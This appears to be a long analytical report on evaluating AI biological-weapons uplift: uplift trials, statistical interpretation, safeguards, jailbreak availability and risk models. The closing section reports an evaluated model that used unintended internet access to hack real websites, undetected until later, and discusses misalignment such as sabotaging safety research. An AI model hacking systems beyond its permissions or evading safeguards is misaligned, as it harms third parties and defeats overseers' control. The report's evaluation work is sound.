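| Marking | Two biologists, who did not know whether a person or a model wrote each answer |
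| Version | Release candidate with trained refusals removed and content filters off; it refused no questions |
| Setup | One prompt, written on separate questions; no web search |
| Baseline | 30 biologists with doctorates, each answering 40 questions in their own field, with web search; average 22% |

The finding could then read:

> The release candidate of Model A, with trained refusals removed and content filters off, correctly answered 122 of 200 written questions about failed laboratory experiments (61%, 95% Wilson interval 54% to 67%). Thirty biologists with doctorates, who could search the web, averaged 22%. On questions of this kind, the model identifies the cause of a failure more often than such biologists do. The test did not measure whether the model can guide work in a laboratory or how often the released version would give the same answers.

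The first sentence is the test result and the second is the capability finding. Readers can accept both whether they think a "High" rating for Model A is deserved or absurd. A reader who doubts either sentence knows what to check, such as the marking or whether 30 biologists were enough.

Neither sentence contains "concerning", "significant" or "only". "Expert-level" would also be a mistake, even though the model beat the experts, because biologists do much more than answer written questions. Words that just describe the size of a difference are less of a problem. SecureBio writes that GPT-6.2 Astra "far exceeded" the experts, and readers can check that against the scores of 61% and 21.6%.

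A finding should include its own limits, because other people will quote it without the rest of the report. Readers can act on a specific limit, such as that nobody tried Model A's advice in a laboratory, but not on "Benchmarks may not reflect real-world performance", which is true of every test. Testing whether the advice helps people in a laboratory requires a trial with human participants.

A report of a failure should also claim only what the test showed. Twenty failed attempts at the hacking task do not establish that "Model A lacks the ability to carry out the attack." If each attempt had a budget of 10 million tokens, the developer could write: "Model A did not complete the attack in 20 attempts of up to 10 million tokens each (95% Wilson interval for its success rate, 0% to 16%). The test did not measure whether the model would succeed with a larger budget or with help from a person."

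## Uplift studies and the verdicts drawn from them

Model A's 122 correct answers don't show whether its advice would help anyone in a laboratory. To find that out, the developer would have to run an uplift study. Several organisations have published such studies, and their verdicts range from reassurance to a warning that AI is lowering the barriers to biological weapons. The verdicts differ mostly because the studies measured different things, but some also go further than the results justify.

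### How the comparison works

Suppose the developer recruits 200 novices and sets them all the same laboratory task. It gives Model A to half of them, chosen at random, so the two groups should differ only by chance in skill, patience and other traits that affect the result. The other half, the control group, use the tools they would otherwise have had, usually web search. If they had only a textbook, Model A would look more helpful than it is. Markers who don't know who had the model then decide which attempts succeeded.

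The developer can express the uplift in at least three ways. The ratio divides one success rate by the other, and the gain subtracts one from the other. The odds ratio, which statistical software often produces, converts each rate to odds (successes divided by failures) and divides one by the other.

| Control group | With Model A | Ratio | Gain | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 4 | 6 points | 4.3 |
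| 20% | 80% | 4 | 60 points | 16 |

In both rows, four times as many novices succeeded with Model A, but that meant six more people in every hundred in the top row and sixty more in the other. When the control group's success rate is low, a small change in it also changes the ratio a lot. If 3% of the controls in the top row had succeeded instead of 2%, the ratio would have dropped from 4 to 2.7. A report should give both success rates so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

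### Plans and written answers

The first public studies tested planning and written answers, which are cheaper and safer to study than laboratory work. In January 2024 RAND, an American research institute, reported an exercise in which small teams planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. RAND overstated this result in its press release, which said that current AI did not meaningfully increase the risk of such an attack. With so few teams, even a useful chatbot could easily have failed to produce a significant difference, and the risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack.

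In the same month, OpenAI published a trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. It randomly gave some of them GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. But "at most" describes the largest effect the data allow, so the claim has to rest on the top of the confidence interval, not on the average.

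The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to OpenAI's statistical correction for testing many outcomes at once. The correction requires stronger evidence for each outcome, which reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI acknowledged that the gain in overall accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that outcome. A strict correction makes sense in a drug trial, where a false alarm means selling a useless drug, but in a safety test a missed effect could be dangerous, so the developer should at least report the result with and without the correction.

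Anthropic ran a planning trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group scored 25% on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.5 times as much. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that this uplift contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

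Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the capability, and even a small trial can support that verdict. The threshold it set for the trial is harder to defend. Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, called it "absurd". When a threshold is a ratio, the control group's score limits how high the result can go. When the controls average 25%, a group that wrote perfect plans would score only four times as much, so no model could reach a ratio of five.

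A high mark for a plan also shows only that the plan persuaded the markers. Someone still has to carry it out.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work. The task was to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five people had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

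Three of the five participants with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt the totals were four and three, so the ratio of successes fell from 3 to 1.3. If o1 made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time. Experts helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

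Romero-Severson and colleagues wrote that their results were "consistent with" uplift, but the results are just as consistent with no uplift, as the researchers more or less admit when they call the study underpowered. They argue that laboratory studies will nearly always be too small for significance tests, and should concentrate on describing where people get stuck and how they use the model. Such descriptions would help a developer design safeguards, but would be less useful to a release committee, which needs to know roughly how large the uplift is.

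In a later and much bigger trial for the research organisation Active Site, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous content.

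For eight weeks, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with safe substitutes for anything dangerous. They had no protocols or technical help. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of the three central tasks as its main outcome.

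Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

| Outcome | Ratio (95% interval) | Gain with AI in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Cell culture (central) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning (central) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production (central) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
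| Pipetting | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| RNA measurement | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The people with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and those who succeeded at cell culture tended to do so sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent, since anyone who gives up early misses all the later ones.

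Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). I would not rely on this result, because it is one comparison among many, and excluding people who dropped out can upset the balance that random assignment created.

After the trial, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Their verdict was that AI from mid-2025 gave novices a modest benefit but did not make them much more likely to finish complex laboratory work.

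### When a null result supports "no uplift"

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. In Active Site's trial, the interval for the main outcome runs up to a ratio of 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the success rate. The AI group would have been ahead if two more of its members had finished.

The trial was uninformative on this point because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the rate they saw in the control group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They would have needed roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

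Whether their verdict follows depends on whether the reader cares about uplift in percentage points or as a ratio. In percentage points, the verdict is well supported, because the interval stops at a gain of 6.9 points, far below the 21.6 points that the researchers had designed the trial to detect. As a ratio, their planned effect was a little over 2, which is still inside the interval, so the data don't rule it out.

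To claim that a model gives no meaningful uplift, a developer should decide in advance how much uplift would be meaningful, then check that the whole interval lies below that limit. Statisticians use this approach in equivalence and non-inferiority tests, for example to show that a cheap drug works about as well as an expensive one. The Active Site result would pass with a limit of 10 points, but not with a limit of 5 points or of a doubled success rate. Choosing the limit is part of the harm verdict, so two readers can accept the interval as a capability finding and still disagree about the limit.

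A developer with these results could write:

Novices with AI models from mid-2025 completed the three central tasks about as often as novices with only the internet (4 of 77 compared with 5 of 76). The 95% interval excludes a gain of more than 7 percentage points but allows a doubling of the success rate.

Careful researchers can also misread a null result in a minor analysis. Hong and colleagues report that participants who used AI more "did not perform better" at cell culture, and they treat this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. They estimated that each standard deviation of extra use multiplied the odds of success by 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. There could easily be a strong link that the trial was too small to detect.

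### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, found much larger effects on biology tasks that people can do at a computer. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds worked through six question sets over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The researchers randomly assigned another 47 people, who had technical degrees and some programming experience, to have AI or not. Each of them typically did one long design or coding task.

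| Test | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 points |
| Work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 points |
| Designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 points |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 points |

Virology troubleshooting has the highest ratio in the table but the smallest of the three gains, because the control group scored so low.

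The paper's abstract reports that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The paper later labels that interval an odds ratio and gives adjusted accuracies of about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4, while applying an odds ratio of 4.16 to 5% gives 18%, so the headline figure is probably an odds ratio. A plainer summary would be that AI raised novices' accuracy about three and a half times, or by about 12 percentage points, but they still got most of the questions wrong.

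Both figures support the researchers' main conclusion that AI substantially helps novices with tasks like these. The conclusion depends heavily on ten people, however many questions they answered. Most of the people who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results. The researchers cite this as a reason to trust that nobody in the control condition cheated, but it also gave people less reason to persist with a question they found hopeless.

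The long virology task was an exception. The researchers gave everyone the scientific paper it was based on, and AI no longer helped. They suggest that this was because participants had to read the right source rather than find it. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks may come from finding information faster. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result needs some caution.

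Zhang and colleagues go further in their discussion and write that AI may be "materially lowering" a historical barrier to biological weapons, the need for expertise and hands-on technical knowledge. Their tasks could show that AI gives novices better answers, but not that novices gain hands-on skill. They call the effect in physical laboratories an open question.

The Active Site trial is the best available evidence on whether benchmark results predict how much models help novices. Participants with AI used models of the same generation, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, but few participants completed the central tasks, with or without AI. Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. For example, the models often gave participants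 incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. The second is that novices may get less out of the models than they could. In the trial, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

In the computer study, too, the models alone often outscored the novices who used them. People who are better at using the models might therefore gain more than either study measured.

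The claim about safeguards is the weakest in the computer study. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, but in the body of the paper, they gave "no indication of difficulty". The researchers had AI models read the participants' written comments and flag any mention of difficulty, so a person who wrote nothing about safeguards counts as having found them easy to get past. The table with the 89.6% figure also shows at least one refusal for about a quarter of participants with AI. Its percentages fit a total of 77, although the study had only 57 participants, so people who worked on several tests may be counted more than once. The researchers conclude that current safety techniques hardly hinder dangerous use, but to support that, they would have needed to ask every participant directly about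 the safeguards or count how many sensitive requests the models answered.

### The ChatGPT agent case

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks for the user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats it as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model can give novices meaningful help with a known threat. The card also includes a study in which novices got no clear benefit from the model. The High rating and the study result can both be right, even though they seem to conflict.

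The novices were contractors with technical backgrounds outside biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes about producing anthrax or the plant toxin abrin. They could use search engines and similar tools in both, and in one they could also use ChatGPT agent.

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

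If the groups are treated as independent, the agent's effect was a gain of about 6 points on abrin (95% interval −3 to 15) and a loss of about 1 point on anthrax (−13 to 11). Five results seem to be missing, since 38 people took the abrin quiz without the agent and only 33 took the anthrax quiz with it. If everyone used the agent on their second quiz, practice or tiredness could also have affected the scores.

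OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as 0.6 standard deviations. Judging from the published intervals, that is about 14 to 16 points. OpenAI tested whether the effect was larger than this, got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99, and concluded that the agent "did not have a large effect".

Failing to show that an effect is above a limit doesn't show that it is below. But OpenAI's p-values were so close to 1 that the reverse test, of whether the effect was smaller than 0.6, would have given about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax. So the data are evidence against a large effect on these quizzes, especially for anthrax, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

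This is compatible with the High rating for several reasons. The novices used a pre-release version of the product, apparently with its safeguards on, and OpenAI reports the study as a test of safeguards. The High threshold is about what the model can do without them. When OpenAI gave seven biosecurity experts a version that almost never refused, they saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought a beginner would still lack practical skill and judgment, and they found errors in the model's advice that could set someone back by months.

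The rating was also a precaution. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. But its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that small improvements could add up and put a model over it. A null result in a one-hour quiz does little to weaken that argument, particularly because OpenAI expects a real attacker to need the model for weeks or months.

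Fortune (2025) explained that OpenAI's High rating "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which presents a precaution as a finding. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, was closer to the system card. It said that OpenAI believed there was a risk that the agent could give such help, and was being cautious.

Later in the card, OpenAI drew a broader conclusion from the null result than the study supported. As part of its argument that the remaining risk was low, it said the risk of users collecting dangerous information piece by piece over many sessions was low "as demonstrated by" the novice study, in which novices "were unable to gain significant uplift". The study had tested for a large effect in a single hour, so it could not show how much someone would learn over many sessions. The word "significant" here also reads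 as though the novices had gained nothing important.

OpenAI's case for releasing ChatGPT Agent depended on its safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary from the blog AI Lab Watch, notes that OpenAI had previously argued instead that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. The commentary mainly questions whether the safeguards would hold against users who keep trying to break them. The model's own training prevented unsafe answers to 88% of one set of difficult prompts and 97% of another, and OpenAI relied on filters and account bans for the rest. A study that gave contractors an hour for each quiz is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

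### Old trials and new models

Uplift trials go out of date quickly. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, with GPT-5 available to them only in the last weeks, and the paper came out the following February. Newer models have scored well above o3 on SecureBio's virology test. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk" or apply to models with better tools. Anyone quoting their upper limit of 2.6 for a typical task should therefore give its date and conditions.

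A positive result is easier to apply to later models than a null one. If models from 2025 helped novices answer virology questions, a stronger model with the same access probably helps at least as much. But if a model fails to help novices in a laboratory, its successor may still help them. Developers can also reasonably extend a precaution to a later model, as OpenAI did when it treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent" (OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card), but that decision provides no new evidence about how much GPT-5 helps a novice.

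The control group also becomes outdated as a baseline. Both the Active Site researchers and Zhang and colleagues kept AI away from their controls, including the AI summaries that search engines now show. This fits OpenAI's definition of High, which compares a model with the tools of 2021. Measuring what a new release adds to the models people can already use would require a control group with those older models, and would probably show a smaller uplift.

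Developers won't be able to repeat an eight-week trial for every release. When they rely on an old one, they should name the models it tested and explain why the result should still apply. Measuring success on an easier task would also make repeat trials more informative. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the controls succeeded at cell culture, so that task gave a much narrower interval for the ratio than the full sequence. However, cell culture is further from the harm people worry about.

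### What each study can support

| Study | Measured | Not measured | Verdict given | Verdict the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Quality of attack plans by small teams | Carrying out a plan; number of attackers | No meaningful increase in risk | No clear difference in plans; a useful effect remains possible |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Accuracy of written answers with GPT-4 | Laboratory work | At most a mild uplift | Small average gains; how large they could be depends on the interval |
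| Anthropic, 2025 | Marks for written plans with Claude Opus 4 | Carrying out a plan | Cannot rule out the capability | The same |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Laboratory success of ten beginners with o1 | Effect size with any precision | Consistent with uplift | Consistent with uplift or with none |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | One-hour quizzes, apparently with safeguards on | The unprotected model; laboratory work; long use | Treated as High; no significant uplift for novices | No large gain on these quizzes; the High rating neither confirmed nor refuted |
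| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory success of 153 novices with mid-2025 models | Obtaining materials; a complete project; later models | No substantial increase in completion, modest benefit | No gain above 7 points on the main outcome; a doubling remains possible |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computer-based biology tasks | Laboratory skill; difficulty with safeguards, asked directly | Substantial uplift; AI may be lowering a barrier to weapons | Substantial uplift on most of these tasks |

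## Getting from a capability to an estimate of risk

Suppose a perfect uplift trial showed that Model A triples a novice's chance of success in the laboratory. The developer still couldn't say how many attacks to expect. Tripling a chance of one in a thousand matters much more if dozens of people try every year than if nobody does.

Ziosi and colleagues explain that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A capability finding gives neither. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) examines what biological tests measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. To estimate risk from a capability finding, a developer has to know who would try to cause harm, how often they would try, what else would stop them, what the model changes and how well the safeguards hold.

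### What the developer has to add

The historical record on who attempts biological attacks is thin. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, cites a count of nine deaths from biological attacks by terrorists between 1970 and 2019. Developers can also look for attempts among their own users. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that it had disrupted malicious operations in seven areas over the previous eight months, including biological misuse. That shows some people do try, but a developer sees only the attempts it detects on its own models, and it can't easily tell which would have gone beyond a conversation.

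Righetti identifies three obstacles for a lone attacker trying to start an epidemic: finding a virus that would spread, getting the materials and working for months without anyone noticing, and doing the laboratory work. The experts he interviewed thought that no single obstacle stops everyone and that removing one would not make success certain. Model A's skill at troubleshooting is relevant only to the laboratory work.

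Experts also disagree about how hard that work is. Many think it depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people struggle to learn from written instructions. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His success shows that a determined person can acquire such skills, but it doesn't show how many others would fail, and making explosives is different from growing viruses. If the paper is right, written advice is more useful to an attacker than many experts think, and Model A's 61% is a better guide to risk.

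Safeguards are hard to express as a single number. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worried most about jailbreaks that work on any dangerous question without making the answers worse. It had earlier predicted that such jailbreaks would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten, and it knew of none in at least the six months before the report. Even if jailbreaks are available on only 10% to 20% of days, a larger share of attackers could get past the filters, because someone with months to spare can wait for a day when a jailbreak works.

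Some attackers might also avoid the filters. Anthropic considered theft of the model and misuse of accounts it had exempted from filtering, including up to 10,000 exemptions at one life sciences company. A developer also can't judge the filters by how often they stop honest users. When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point, which shows that the safeguards are broad but not that they would stop a determined attacker.

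### Is safety a property of the model?

Some researchers object to calling a model safe or dangerous at all, because so much depends on people and defences outside it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. One of their examples is a persuasive email. The text may be the same whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so the model has no way to distinguish them. The rest of the scheme, such as a malicious link, makes the email an attack, and email providers can look for that. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences should mostly lie outside the model.

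This is a good reason not to write "Model A is dangerous" without naming a user, a purpose and a set of defences, but a weaker reason to ignore what the model can do. If nothing else changes, a model that gives better laboratory advice makes an attack more likely to succeed wherever somebody is trying to carry one out. The capability finding is therefore useful in every context, even though we can't infer the context from it.

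The argument is also stronger for email than for biological viruses. Anthropic says even a modest increase in risk should be a high priority because strong defences against biological weapons are hard to build and there may be no early warning. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, but Righetti notes that some don't. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over the context in which it is used, since users can remove the safeguards. The model's ability is one of the few things about its future use that the developer can measure before publication.

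### A risk estimate for Model A

The simplest way to combine these inputs is to multiply them:

Added events a year = attempts a year × success rate without AI × (multiplier − 1) × share not stopped by safeguards

The multiplier is the probability that an attempt succeeds with the model divided by the probability that it succeeds without the model. Subtracting 1 removes the successes that would have happened anyway. The table shows the calculation for two sets of invented inputs.

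| Input | Lower case | Higher case | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2 | 5 | 2.5 times |
| Success rate without AI | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 times |
| Multiplier | 3 | 5 | 2 times |
| Share not stopped by safeguards | 20% | 80% | 4 times |
| **Added events a year** | **0.0008** | **0.08** | **100 times** |

Model A scores 122 out of 200 in both cases, but it adds an average of one successful attack every 1,250 years in the lower case and one every 12.5 years in the higher case.

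The score is relevant only to the multiplier and doesn't determine its value. The multiplier compares attackers who have the model with attackers who don't, over a whole attack. Dividing Model A's 61% by the experts' 22% gives 2.8, but that ratio compares a model with experts on written questions. An uplift trial comes closer to measuring the multiplier, though Active Site's was too imprecise to exclude a multiplier of 1, which would mean no added risk.

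Even a perfect trial would leave most of the uncertainty. If the developer knew that the multiplier was exactly 4, the estimates would still span a fiftyfold range, from 0.0012 to 0.06 events a year. The developer has more control over the safeguards. Cutting the share of attackers who get through from 80% to 5% would lower the higher estimate from 0.08 to 0.005, and the same sixteenfold reduction would apply whatever the true number of attackers.

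This product is too simple in several ways. It holds the number of attempts fixed, although a capable model might encourage more people to try. In the lower case, the expected number of successful attacks without AI is 0.002 a year. Suppose Model A's release doubled the attempts from two to four a year, and the people its filters stopped went ahead without the model. The expected number of successful attacks would be 4 × 0.1% × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1), or 0.0056 a year. Model A would have added 0.0036 successful attacks a year, more than four times the original estimate.

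Multiplying averages can also give the wrong estimate if the most skilled attackers are the best at getting past the filters. Suppose that a fifth of attackers have some training and succeed 0.4% of the time without AI, while the rest succeed 0.025% of the time. The average is still 0.1%. But if the trained fifth are exactly the ones the filters fail to stop, the lower estimate rises from 0.0008 to 0.0032.

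The product also leaves out how many people an attack would kill and what attackers would do if they could not use Model A. If a rival offers an equally capable model without filters, attackers can switch to it, so Model A adds little risk by itself even if the two models together add a lot. Anthropic's February report addresses this by rating both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The two ratings were the same.

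For the lower and higher cases, the developer could write:

> Releasing Model A with its filters would add an estimated 0.0008 to 0.08 successful attacks of this kind a year. The range depends most on how often attempts succeed without AI and on how many attackers get past the filters. Our figures for both are judgments, and our test of 200 questions measured neither. The estimate assumes that the release does not lead more people to attempt such attacks.

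### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Righetti built a fuller version of this calculation. It covers attacks in which an individual or a group of up to five people starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He compared today's risk with the risk in a scenario where a randomised trial finds that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus. In this scenario, AI also helps them write a satisfactory plan of attack. The table gives his central estimates, with an arrow where AI changes them.

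| Input | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could carry out the plan without being stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that the virus starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

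In Righetti's simulations, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%). Multiplying the central estimates by hand gives 0.16% and 1.1%. His table labels the third input as the share of people who would be "caught or otherwise stopped", but he treats it as a success rate when discussing the reviewers' answers, and only that reading gives a result close to 1.05%. Readers can find and correct a slip like this because he published the inputs.

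They can also check how much of the increase comes from the capability the trial would measure. If only the science graduates' success rate changes, from 1% to 11%, the yearly chance rises to about 0.47%. That rise is roughly a third of the full increase. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that the same AI would also help doctorate holders and people without science degrees, and that more people would try if they expected to succeed. He states these assumptions openly and they are plausible, but it would be wrong to write that the trial had shown a sevenfold rise in risk.

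Righetti values the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that the scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. That definition describes how bad an outcome is, but Righetti's figure is a yearly average over many years in which nothing happens and a few in which millions might die. Treating the two as equivalent is a further judgment, which a reader can reject while accepting his risk model.

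Anthropic used a shorter chain for novel biological weapons in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company put the chance that each threat actor makes a serious attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5% to 20% a decade. The overall estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 a decade, which matches the product of the three probabilities if there are about ten such actors. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest.

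Mowshowitz thinks several of these inputs are too low, especially the chance of accidental release. He is also suspicious of arguments that an event is unlikely because it needs several unlikely steps. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. For instance, a state that believes it can succeed is more likely to try, so an estimate of how often states try should depend on how capable they are.

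### What experts forecast

Developers can also ask people to estimate the risk directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models had several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

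Models now score far above individual experts on SecureBio's virology test, but that doesn't establish that the current risk is 1.5%, because a top team is harder to match than an individual, and matching one was only one of the capabilities in the question. The 0.3% can't be compared directly with Righetti's 0.15%, because he included smaller epidemics but counted only those that lone attackers started deliberately.

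A median can hide a great deal of disagreement. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates:

| Yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker | Today | With the AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Median of the 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

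The medians are close, but the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. On some inputs, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. The uncertainty also grew with each step of the model. The range was about tenfold for the number of people able to make a virus, about a hundredfold for the chance of an epidemic, and about a thousandfold for expected deaths.

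In a structured survey that Righetti drew on, experts and superforecasters were especially divided over whether any known virus design could start an epidemic, and each group split into two camps. When opinion divides like that, the median may be a view that hardly anyone holds. A developer that quotes such a forecast should give the spread of individual answers and explain why they differ.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later paper, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compares related forecasts with the results of a laboratory trial whose figures match Active Site's. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices with only the internet to complete the three central tasks, and 27% of those with AI. In the trial, 7% of the internet-only group and 5% of the AI group completed them. Superforecasters' predictions were more accurate than those of experts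 in biosecurity or virology.

After seeing the results, most forecasters lowered their estimates for 2028 only slightly. A small change is defensible, because the trial did not rule out a large effect and gave no evidence about how many people would attempt an attack. But the forecasters had wrongly expected AI to more than double the success rate in the trial, which is a reason to be cautious about their estimates of AI's effect on epidemics.

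The forecasts of epidemics are almost impossible to check. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%. If it is 1.5% a year, the chance is still 86%. Ten years without one would therefore do little to show which estimate was better.

### The rating changes of August 2026

A risk estimate can change even if a model's abilities do not. In Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026, two risk ratings rose from "very low" to "low", and Anthropic attributed neither change to a new finding about what its models could do.

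Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions in a way that could lead to catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. The report also described Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not give the model as its reason for raising the rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but raised the rating because it was less certain of them.

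Part of Anthropic's case for low risk was that it would probably notice if a model misbehaved. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. The incidents weaken Anthropic's case for low risk, although they aren't evidence about capability.

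Mowshowitz also argued that the overall rating could hardly have stayed at "very low", because Anthropic had rated one part of the total, the risk from misalignment that someone deliberately engineers, as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He would have leaned towards "medium", but he doubts that these levels are strictly defined. Without strict definitions, readers can't tell whether Anthropic's estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. The decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", according to a review of the report that Anthropic asked Claude to write.

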